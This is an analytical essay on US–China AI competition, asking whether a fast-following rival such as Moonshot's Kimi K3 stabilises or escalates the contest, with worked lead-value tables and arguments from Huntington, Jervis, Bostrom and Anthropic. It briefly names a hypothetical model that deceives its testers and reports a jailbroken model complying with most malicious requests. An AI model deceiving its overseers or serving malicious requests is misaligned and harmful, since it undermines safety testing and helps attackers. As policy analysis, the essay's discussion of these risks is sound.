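# Does Rapid Catch-Up in AI Steady or Inflame the Competition Between States?

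## What it means to catch up in AI, and what stability means here

Developers in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have led, but the Chinese companies have been closing the gap. The German broadcaster DW put the gap at a few months, down from as much as five years, in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

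On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The company's *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the most powerful American models on sale, and ahead of every other model it tested. Within a week US officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's outputs, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions "will be on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in a statement that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry complained that Washington was ignoring the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases, which it regarded as a sign of Chinese skill.

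Whether this kind of closeness should reassure or alarm people who worry about conflict between the two states depends on how the follower gets close and on what one hopes to keep stable. If a rival can match any new model within months, neither government has much to gain from rushing for the lead, or much to fear from losing it for a while. Yet threats followed K3 within days, and analysts quoted in CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful a US China feud threatens safety efforts*, a Reuters story, feared that retaliation could sink an AI dialogue the two governments had planned for September.

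### How developers make a frontier model

The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Each is a neural network, a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the network in two main stages.

In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, often with images and audio. The network predicts the next fragment of each passage, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, since these all help with prediction. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International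 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. The scores may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks have been central to the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Until about 2024, most progress came from larger pretraining runs. Since then, more of it has come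 from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The change matters for followers because a stronger model can write much of the material that post-training needs.

### What it takes, and where a follower can save

An AI developer needs compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips, and it is the largest expense. According to the research group Epoch AI, compute for research and training took about 42 per cent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. The shares at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 45 and 59 per cent over the parts of that year for which they had published accounts. The Anthropic figure is the least certain because it rests on press reports of the company's projections.

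Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also for Epoch AI, calculate the cost of a training run by dividing its number of arithmetic operations by the number one chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. An Nvidia H800 has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. If it works at a quarter of that peak and rents for $2 an hour, which are middling values in their ranges, a run of 10^25 operations needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. But they estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and other research.

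Algorithms are the design of the network and the method for training it, and a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same compute. Moonshot, for example, says K3's new design and training method use compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor's. Data includes text for pretraining, worked examples for fine-tuning and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Skilled people decide which experiments are worth running and remember which ones failed.

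A follower can save on compute, algorithms, data and people. It can save compute by skipping experiments whose results it already knows. If so, a larger share of its research compute should go to final runs. Denain and Wu found that this share was 23 per cent at MiniMax but only 12 per cent at Z.ai, against 10 per cent at OpenAI, so the evidence is inconclusive. A follower can also copy or reconstruct algorithms that others invented. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It can have a stronger model write its training examples, and researchers have fine-tuned very capable models on as few as 1,000 of these. It can also pay its staff less. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts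 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, even after adjustment for purchasing power, though the higher pay also draws talent away from the follower. But a follower cannot copy chips, and Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together.

### Five channels of catch-up

A fast follower is a company or state that reproduces the leader's capabilities within months. It can do this in five ways.

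- It can learn from published research, by reading other developers' papers and technical reports and rebuilding the methods.
- It can start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and train it further.
- It can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- It can hire researchers who have worked for the leader and who know what succeeded there and what did not.
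- It can resort to espionage, stealing code, training recipes or the weights themselves through hackers or insiders.

These channels shorten different parts of the work. An open-weight model can let the follower skip pretraining. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, calls models made by modifying a base model "derivatives". Distillation mainly speeds up post-training. Papers and new hires reduce the number of experiments needed, and a thief who obtained the weights would have the finished model at once. The law also treats the channels differently. Anyone may read a paper, and stealing trade secrets is a crime. Distillation lies in between. Many developers practise it to some degree, but the leading American companies object when a rival does it covertly and in bulk. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it "almost certain" that China would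 continue to use economic espionage and recruit foreign talent.

Outsiders can rarely tell which channel contributed most in a given case. US officials attributed K3's success to distillation, but Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of it came from the talent, infrastructure and money behind the model. The Chinese ministry alleged that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

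The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower matching it. Comparisons of public releases can make it look shorter than it is, because the leader may be holding back a stronger model. Parity means a lag too short for either side to count on using its lead, so it has no fixed length in months. A three-month lag amounts to parity if an army needs a year to turn a new model into a working weapon, but it is a real advantage if the army needs only three weeks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a long American lead, expects states to field new military capabilities within weeks. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) is less sure how quickly a lead turns into power, and says the two governments are betting differently on this.

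### Two meanings of "diffusion"

Writers on this competition use "diffusion" in two senses. It can mean the spread from leader to follower of the ability to build frontier-level AI, which the five channels bring about, or the adoption of AI by firms, offices and households across an economy. JPMorganChase means adoption when it contrasts China's emphasis on "broader diffusion" with the American concentration on the frontier.

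A country can be ahead in building AI and behind in adopting it, or the reverse, and adoption is hard to measure. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out conflicting surveys. In one from 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. Microsoft's researchers estimated in late 2025 that 15 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26 per cent in the United States. Some American adoption also relies on Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen for customer service. Anthropic treats adoption as a separate front of the competition and warns that a state with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by putting them to use faster. That may be so, but whether followers can build what leaders build is a different question. From here on,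 "diffusion" means the spread of the ability to build AI, and "adoption" means the spread of its use.

### Stability in three parts

President Trump's meeting with President Xi during his May 2026 state visit to China promoted the idea of a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The term comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, where it meant that neither side gains by building more weapons and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Both conditions carry over to AI, but stability there also requires a third, because an unsafe AI model can harm the country that built it as well as its rivals.

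The competition is more stable, first, when the incentive to race is weaker. To race is to go faster, or accept more risk, than one would without a rival. A company races when it cuts testing short to release before a competitor. A government races when it spends heavily on its own developers or tries to slow the other side's, for instance through export controls, which require a licence to sell goods such as advanced chips to certain countries. Observers can look for shorter testing periods, surges in state spending, and new restrictions soon after a rival's advance.

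Stability also requires that states have little incentive to strike or sabotage each other. A state might corrupt a rival's training run, or disable or even bomb a data centre. The temptation should be greatest for a government that expects to fall behind for good. *Before parity*, a spring 2026 essay in China Books Review, applies this to Beijing: "The further behind China perceives itself to be, the greater its incentives for sabotage." The incentive depends on the perceived lag, which may be wrong. Espionage differs from sabotage because a thief wants the victim to keep producing things worth stealing, but the victim may not be able to tell at first whether an intruder means to copy files or destroy them.

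The remaining condition for stability is that developers have time to examine a model for safety before they release it, and that governments can make commitments and believe each other's. A little of this exists already. Under President Biden, the United States and China agreed that humans alone would control nuclear weapons, and they held one official AI dialogue, in Switzerland. Signs of further progress would be published safety evaluations, voluntary delays, and talks that continue despite a trade dispute.

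The same change can improve one of these conditions and worsen another. Suppose the lag shrinks from a year to two months. If *Before parity* is right, China would have less reason for sabotage. If Anthropic is right, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release AI systems without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

*Before parity* and Anthropic disagree about when agreements are possible. *Before parity* draws on the history of nuclear weapons, comparing China to the Soviet Union, and concludes that credible talks about control must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Anthropic expects engagement to be most productive when the United States has a large advantage. That conclusion suits Anthropic's business, since it sells models in competition with the Chinese companies and, according to CTV News, has lobbied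 Washington against their cheaper products. This does not make the conclusion false, and a single official dialogue is too little evidence to settle the question.

Analysts hold three views of how fast following affects competition between states. Some think it lowers the stakes, because no state can gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals) if others soon copy whatever it builds. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. Anthropic and others who favour a wide lead argue that a near-tie leads competitors to abandon caution, and that the United States and its allies would be safer with a lead of 12 to 24 months. Others expect escalation, in which each Chinese advance leads Washington, out of fear, to impose new restrictions and each restriction spurs China to rely on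 itself, much like the cycle that Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes.

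## The case that rapid catching up lowers the stakes

People who find fast following reassuring argue that if rivals copy a capability within months, reaching it first gives a state too little time to build a decisive strategic advantage. If nobody can win outright, they argue, governments have less reason to skip safety work to get ahead or to attack a rival who seems about to win.

### What a short lead is worth

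Suppose two states would each reach some new capability in three years if neither hurried. One is considering a $100 billion crash programme that would get it there in one year, 24 months early. The capability is worth $10 billion a month to the leader until the rival has it too, and nothing after that. The rival runs no programme of its own but copies the leader's result after a lag.

| Lag | Months the leader is alone | Value of the lead | Cost of the programme | Net result |
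|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 18 | $180 billion | $100 billion | $80 billion gain |
| 10 months | 10 | $100 billion | $100 billion | zero |
| 4 months | 4 | $40 billion | $100 billion | $60 billion loss |

The programme is no longer worth its cost when the lag falls below ten months. In general, a programme that saves s months at a cost C is worth it if v × min(s, L) is greater than C, where v is the monthly value of the lead, L is the lag and min(s, L) is the smaller of s and L. Saving more than L months adds no value, because the rival catches up L months after the leader arrives, however early that is.

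A short lag therefore caps the value of speed, though some hurrying still makes sense. If the lag is four months, no programme can earn more than $40 billion, but one that saved four months for $20 billion would be worth funding.

The same calculation applies to the state that is behind. Suppose it loses $10 billion for every month that only its rival has the capability, and that sabotaging the rival would bring retaliation costing it $100 billion. Sabotage could save it up to $180 billion if it expected to trail by 18 months, but only $40 billion if it expected to trail by four.

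This assumes that the leader's benefit ends when the follower catches up. With a four-month lag, the crash programme still pays off if being first also brings a lasting gain worth more than $60 billion, such as customers who never switch or a hidden foothold in the rival's networks. Even without a lasting gain, it pays off if each month of lead is worth more than $25 billion. The example also leaves out the possibility that the rival speeds up in response, which formal models of races include.

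### Older versions of the argument

*Arms Races*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), distinguishes races in quantity, in which states build more of the same weapons, from races in quality, in which they replace their weapons with better ones. In a race in quantity, the state with more resources and determination pulls ahead and usually stays there, but in a race in quality, each new weapon cancels much of the old lead. Huntington thought that races in quality tend "toward equality", and that equality makes war less likely. He also thought they strained societies less, because new weapons replace old ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden battleships.

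Huntington gave two reasons why innovators cannot keep their lead. First, scientists who work separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. Second, a new weapon takes years to get from design to mass production, and by then news of it has leaked and the rival has started its own. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb only ten months after the United States. He considered the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb an exception, because the Americans had developed it during an earlier war.

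His first reason applies to AI better than his second. A developer can copy a finished model at once and needs only chips to run it, so there is no long wait for factories. But military adoption may still be slow. Alvin Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society essay on the AI race, says that certifying a model for classified American military work can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. If such delays are typical, a rival could copy a capability before the leader's own forces had it in service. Anthropic, by contrast, forecasts that states will field new capabilities within weeks.

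Huntington's conclusion was optimistic, but he also thought war most likely early in a race and just before one side overtakes the other, when the state about to lose its superiority may strike while it still can. German leaders considered such a strike in 1875 as France rebuilt its army. On this account, the approach to parity is more dangerous than parity itself, and other states are now catching up with the United States.

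The historical evidence for his main claim is also thin. Editors who reprinted the essay in 1987 classified the twelve races on his list that had ended. Four of the five that led to war were races in quantity and the fifth was mixed, which fits his view. But two of the four that petered out were also races in quantity, and none of the twelve was purely a race in quality.

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a world with more nuclear states could be more peaceful. In his view, a state that can still hit a few enemy cities after being attacked gives the enemy little reason to attack, and a larger arsenal adds little. He also doubted that preventive strikes work, because an attacker that hits a nuclear programme early must be ready to strike again or occupy the country, and one that waits risks a nuclear reply. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in 1981,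 he expected Arab states to become more determined and more secretive.

Waltz's argument gives limited support to rapid catch-up in AI, since he held that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons is "better than no spread and better ...". He argued that states need time to learn to live with a new weapon, and a lag of a few months gives them very little.

Nuclear weapons also differ from AI more fundamentally, because a missile can destroy a city even if the enemy has better missiles. An AI system that attacks computer networks may have to beat another that defends them, so a slightly better model could make its predecessor useless, much as the British Dreadnought of 1906 outclassed older battleships. Being nearly level would then protect a state less than a small nuclear arsenal does. The claim is disputed even for nuclear weapons. In a later debate with Waltz, also published as *The Spread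 of Nuclear Weapons*, Scott Sagan reached the opposite conclusion, that "more will be worse".

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) applied the question to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. He argued that technologies with commercial uses spread faster than purely military ones, because companies everywhere have a reason to copy them. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted them, while stealth aircraft have proved unusually hard to imitate. Horowitz expected rivals to catch up quickly, and the advantage of being first to shrink, if armed forces can use much the same algorithms as businesses. He expected leads to last longer if the most useful military systems have no civilian counterpart, or if computing costs are too high for most countries.

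Even so, Horowitz expected a security dilemma whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. States fear falling behind for good when diffusion is slow, and feel they must "race just to keep up" when it is rapid. A rival's progress in AI is also harder to measure than its progress on an aircraft carrier, so governments may assume the worst.

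He added that armed forces unable to keep a lead in quality may try to win through numbers instead. But Huntington thought races in numbers were more likely to end in war than races in quality. If both were right, rapid diffusion of AI models could push states towards a more dangerous competition in drones and other hardware.

### Who holds the view now

Writers on AI today mostly argue that nobody will win outright. They are more cautious about saying that a close contest is safe.

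Graylin comes closest to making the full argument. He puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and notes that it shrank while Washington was tightening export controls. He thinks any lead in software is temporary and that decisive advantage may be "a mirage". As an example, he says OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos, a model that drew attention for its hacking ability. But both companies are American, so the example shows that one company's lead can vanish quickly, not that China could have caught up as fast. Graylin also doesn't rely on a small gap alone to keep the peace, and wants the United States to narrow its export controls and open talks with China on safety.

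In *The Myth of the AI Race*, the political scientist Colin Kahl (2026) expects an "asymmetric" division, with the United States and China leading in different fields. American companies have better models and control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, against about 10 per cent for Chinese ones. Chinese companies may do better at spreading cheaper models abroad and building AI into machines and factories. Kahl thinks neither side is likely to win decisively, but he does not welcome the narrowing gap. He warns that selling advanced American chips to China could help bring about this division, and he wants Washington to manage the shared risks with Beijing.

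In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Wang doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on it, just as it could not keep one on the bomb. Roggeveen adds that it mattered a great deal who built the bomb first during the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered much in the Cold War. The value of a lead thus depends partly on whether the rivals are already fighting for survival. Roggeveen does not claim that parity would keep them from fighting.

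In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a country with lax safety rules suffers most of the resulting accidents itself, so it has no obvious reason to compete by loosening them. This argument does not depend on the lag. They compare AI with nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. But they leave out military AI, where a state is most likely to fear a rival's lead. They also oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who has advanced AI, because they think it concentrates power and makes societies less resilient.

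Of these writers, Huntington claims most directly that equality itself reduces the danger of war. Waltz bases his case on the ability to retaliate, which does not require equality.

### What if capability jumps?

Even a short lead could be decisive if it came at the right moment. According to Wang, some people in Silicon Valley expect an AI above a certain threshold to improve itself into a superintelligence within weeks or hours. The lab or state that controlled it might then cripple an enemy's military command or gain a scientific lead that nobody could close. If AI made the leader's research five times faster, the leader would make as much progress during a four-month lead as it previously made in 20 months.

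Graylin replies that AI progress is continuous and has no finish line. If capability rises in small steps, a follower four months behind always has a model almost as good as the leader's, and the leader never has a month when it alone can do something decisive. He argues that even a state that built superintelligence first would have to use it untested in an all-out attack before its lead ran out, and would then face devastating retaliation.

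This reply works best as a description of progress so far. A record of steady gains cannot rule out a later acceleration, and Wang makes an exception for an advantage that is "decisive immediately". In *Diffuse and Democratize*, Masoud (2026), a Georgetown University student, separates the pace of AI progress from the ease of copying it. A sudden advance might give only a brief lead if rivals can quickly reproduce it, but the lead could last if reproducing it takes enormous computing power. On Kahl's figures, American companies have about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones.

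Nuclear weapons are a separate reason to doubt that a jump would be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of task, would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from outside networks. This argument holds whatever the lag, but it applies only to states with secure nuclear forces.

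In the same volume, though, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a rival's imminent breakthrough could prompt a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself, and suggests that a faster and more open race might shorten it. The worked example leaves out this uncertainty because it assumes that both states know the lag. A government that expected to trail by 18 months could still choose sabotage even if the true lag were four months.

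## The case for keeping a wide lead

A short lag makes rushing less rewarding, but it also leaves the leader little time to be careful. People who want the United States to stay well ahead of China think the lack of time is the greater danger. They want a lead long enough that the United States can use part of it to work on safety.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic gives the fullest version of this view in its May 2026 paper, which imagines two futures for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. Anthropic thinks this would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. In the second, Chinese models trail by a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad. Anthropic wants to avoid this "destabilizing neck-and-neck race".

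In May it estimated that America led by "at least several months", so its goal would require a much wider gap. It asks Washington for three policies. The first is to stop Chinese developers from getting American chips through smugglers or overseas data centres, and to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The second is to make large-scale covert distillation clearly illegal and help companies detect it. The third is to promote American AI abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on cheaper Chinese systems. The first two policies would widen the gap, while the third would mainly win customers for American companies, including Anthropic.

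Anthropic has a lot to gain from a wide lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it is beating OpenAI, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. But it has also turned business away. In September 2025 it stopped serving any company with majority owners based in China, wherever the company operated. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, said that no other frontier developer had gone so far.

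### What the leader can do with spare months

Suppose the leader discovers that its newest model deceives the people testing it, and stops improving its models for six weeks to fix the problem. Its rival carries on at the usual pace.

| Time the leader spends on safety | Lead left after a 3-month lag | Lead left after a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pause | 1.5 months | 10.5 months |
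| Two six-week pauses | none | 9 months |
| Four six-week pauses | none, and it trails by 3 months | 6 months |

One pause uses up half of the short lead but only an eighth of the long one. A leader that began three months ahead would lose first place if it paused for each of four new models. Anthropic expects governments in a close race to avoid regulating because requiring those pauses by law would mean deliberately giving up first place. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has turned this into a rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

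The table assumes that the rival's progress does not depend on the leader's. The rival in the earlier crash-programme example only copied. Such a rival can draw level during a long pause, but it then has nothing left to copy, and the old lag returns when the leader starts again. Real followers are somewhere in between. The essay *America First* suggests that slowing American progress would probably slow open models elsewhere too. If half of a follower's progress came from copying, a six-week pause would shorten the lead by about three weeks. This is awkward for Anthropic, which attributes China's closeness partly to distillation, because the larger that part is, the less an American pause would shorten the lead.

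In November 2026 Anthropic announced a real delay of about this length, although American models were only months ahead. It postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks while its other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay therefore gives up little of the lead, but it also adds little time before those capabilities arrive.

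A stricter measure would slow progress more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If only American companies waited and China's progress were unaffected, the longer of these delays would use up a three-month lead but not a 12-month one.

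The lead needed therefore depends on how much time safety work takes, and estimates differ enormously. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, starting from a tenfold American advantage in compute. That figure excludes a full pause, which most of its supporters want both countries to observe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks "an extra year or two" of work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Lifland thinks the work needs many years and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

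The case for a lead of 12 to 24 months is strongest if Amodei's estimate is about right. It is weaker if Astral Codex Ten is right, because even a narrow lead would then leave room for precautions, or if Lifland is right, because even 24 months would not be enough. Lifland wants an agreement with China.

### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out much of this logic in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before Chinese models were a concern. He considered what would happen if developers promptly released their source code and published all their methods. Everyone would have the same algorithms, so only compute and data would separate the leader from the rest.

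With rivals close behind, the leader could not pause without risking its lead. If a way of controlling an AI took six months to build and test after the AI itself was working, a less careful team might overtake one that did this work. Accepting a safe design that performed worse, such as one that ran a hundred times slower, would carry the same risk. With many teams near the front, Bostrom expected at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

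Bostrom also saw several advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. It lets outsiders examine a developer's safety work, where they may be especially useful because people can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Developers who expect to share the benefits whoever wins also have less reason to put speed before safety. He favoured openness about safety techniques and goals. He thought openness about code and science would do most harm in the last stage before superintelligence, and perhaps little before then, since the knowledge would spread anyway. He called his conclusions tentative.

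Bostrom made the argument about developers, and Anthropic applies it to states. A company that wants to pause needs a margin over its nearest competitor, wherever that competitor is. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, a 12-month American lead over China does not let Anthropic pause on its own. To address this, Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

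### Authoritarian governments and open weights

Anthropic would want an American lead even if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones. It argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch and punish others, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also expects the countries that build the strongest AI systems to shape the rules for those systems. It says that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

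A lead helps more with the military part of this argument than with the domestic part. A government can automate surveillance with a model that is two years old, so a wide lead might delay such repression but wouldn't prevent it. In a conflict between states, having the better model at the time matters more.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions both parts of this case. He compares the fear that Chinese AI will entrench repression around the world to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy, and thinks both overestimate technology's influence. He also notes that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

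Open-weight models raise a separate worry, that criminals and terrorists could misuse them. Chinese developers often release their weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, which may be weak to begin with. Anthropic cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. These figures describe Chinese practice, but they don't show that a close race makes American companies less careful.

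The lag also determines how long everyone else has to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers soon fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared after 12 months instead of three, defenders would have four times as long to repair such flaws.

Other American companies see openness differently. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a letter in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 others opposed a ban on open weights. They argued that attackers can also breach closed models, and that open ones let more people find and fix problems. Anthropic opposes a ban too, but wants compulsory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Washington would struggle to enforce that on a company that publishes its weights from Beijing. Anthropic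 also says that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. If that continues, the part of its case that concerns open weights will weaken.

### Would the leader use the time for safety?

A lead doesn't oblige its holder to be careful. A company that is 12 months ahead could use all of that time to get further ahead. American policy treated the country's lead as a way to win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how that policy came to combine slowing China with helping American companies pursue artificial general intelligence.

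Amodei admits in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He hopes that a leader with good safety practices will attract talented staff and customers, which will push its competitors to adopt the same practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He doesn't think its safety practices are good enough to justify this.

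Amodei's best answer is to make caution compulsory. Besides the waiting period, he wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block the training or use of a model that is too dangerous. Mowshowitz reports and shares Amodei's view that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. But such a law would make companies careful with any lead large enough to allow the precautions. A wider lead would help only by making the law easier to pass and keep.

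### How a wide lead looks from Beijing

Bauschard accepts that the United States must keep up with China, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

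With the invented figures in the earlier sabotage example, an attack becomes worthwhile once the lag exceeds ten months, and Anthropic's entire target range is longer than that. Bostrom's argument could alarm a rival even more, because he suggests that a leader might use its margin to arrange enough global coordination to permanently stop anyone from launching unsafe AI.

Anthropic argues that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression and give Washington leverage to seek cooperation, and says it supports safety talks with China. Deterrence is a reasonable answer to the fear of an ordinary attack, but a weaker one if Beijing expects its position to keep getting worse, as it would if the American lead kept growing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept any agreement to slow down that left it permanently in second place.

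### Can anyone keep a 12-month lead?

Anthropic thinks compute makes a wide lead possible. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another estimate is that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound, because a developer with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and stronger models then help to build the next ones.

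Rostoum expects export controls to delay China's development of advanced AI by only "a handful of years." That might be enough if, as Anthropic expects, the decisive period comes by 2028. The disagreement is partly about timing. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. If AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, a temporary lead could end before it matters, and the controls might meanwhile have pushed China to build its own advanced chip industry.

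Moonshot released Kimi K3 two months after Anthropic's paper, but the model is a poor test of the plan in that paper. Anthropic had argued that the existing controls were too leaky to hold China back, and in November Amodei was still asking Congress for three more bills, including one on chip security.

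## The case that catching up provokes escalation

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions and Amodei asked Congress for tighter chip controls. Supporters of a wide lead want more such measures, but a third group of analysts thinks these reactions are the main danger.

People who hold this view expect tension to build in steps, even if neither government wants a conflict. When the follower closes the gap, the leader does not know whether the follower will stop at parity, so it restricts chip sales or access to models. The follower sees this as an attempt to hold it back permanently and spends heavily on chips of its own. The leader takes that spending as a sign that the follower was preparing for a confrontation all along, and tightens the restrictions further.

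Chinese leaders have described their side of the cycle. In March 2023, five months after Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China must master advanced chips and basic software for itself. The "strategic stability" described in Fudan University's account of the May 2026 summit would suit a country that feels contained, but also one that needs a few quiet years to overtake its rival.

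### Why a small margin makes a leader jumpy

The theory behind this view begins with Jervis (1978), who asks in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* why two states might arm against each other even if both would rather leave things as they are. Each can arm or hold back, and the worst result for either is to hold back while the other arms. Jervis thinks the fear of this result drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state can wait to see what its rival does only if it could survive this result. Otherwise, it must react to the first ambiguous sign.

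His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters answered that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

An 18-month lead in AI would give Washington this kind of margin, with time to find out how a Chinese company had built a surprising new model. With a two-month lead, it would have to guess. If Jervis is right, a state will react faster, more harshly and on weaker evidence as its lead shrinks. The quick accusation against Moonshot over K3 fits this pattern, although US officials may have had good evidence by then.

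The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether defence is easier than attack and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is easier, a state can offset its rival's new weapons by spending less than the rival did, so each response is smaller than the last and the arms race dies down. If states can tell the weapons apart, a state can protect itself without alarming its rivals.

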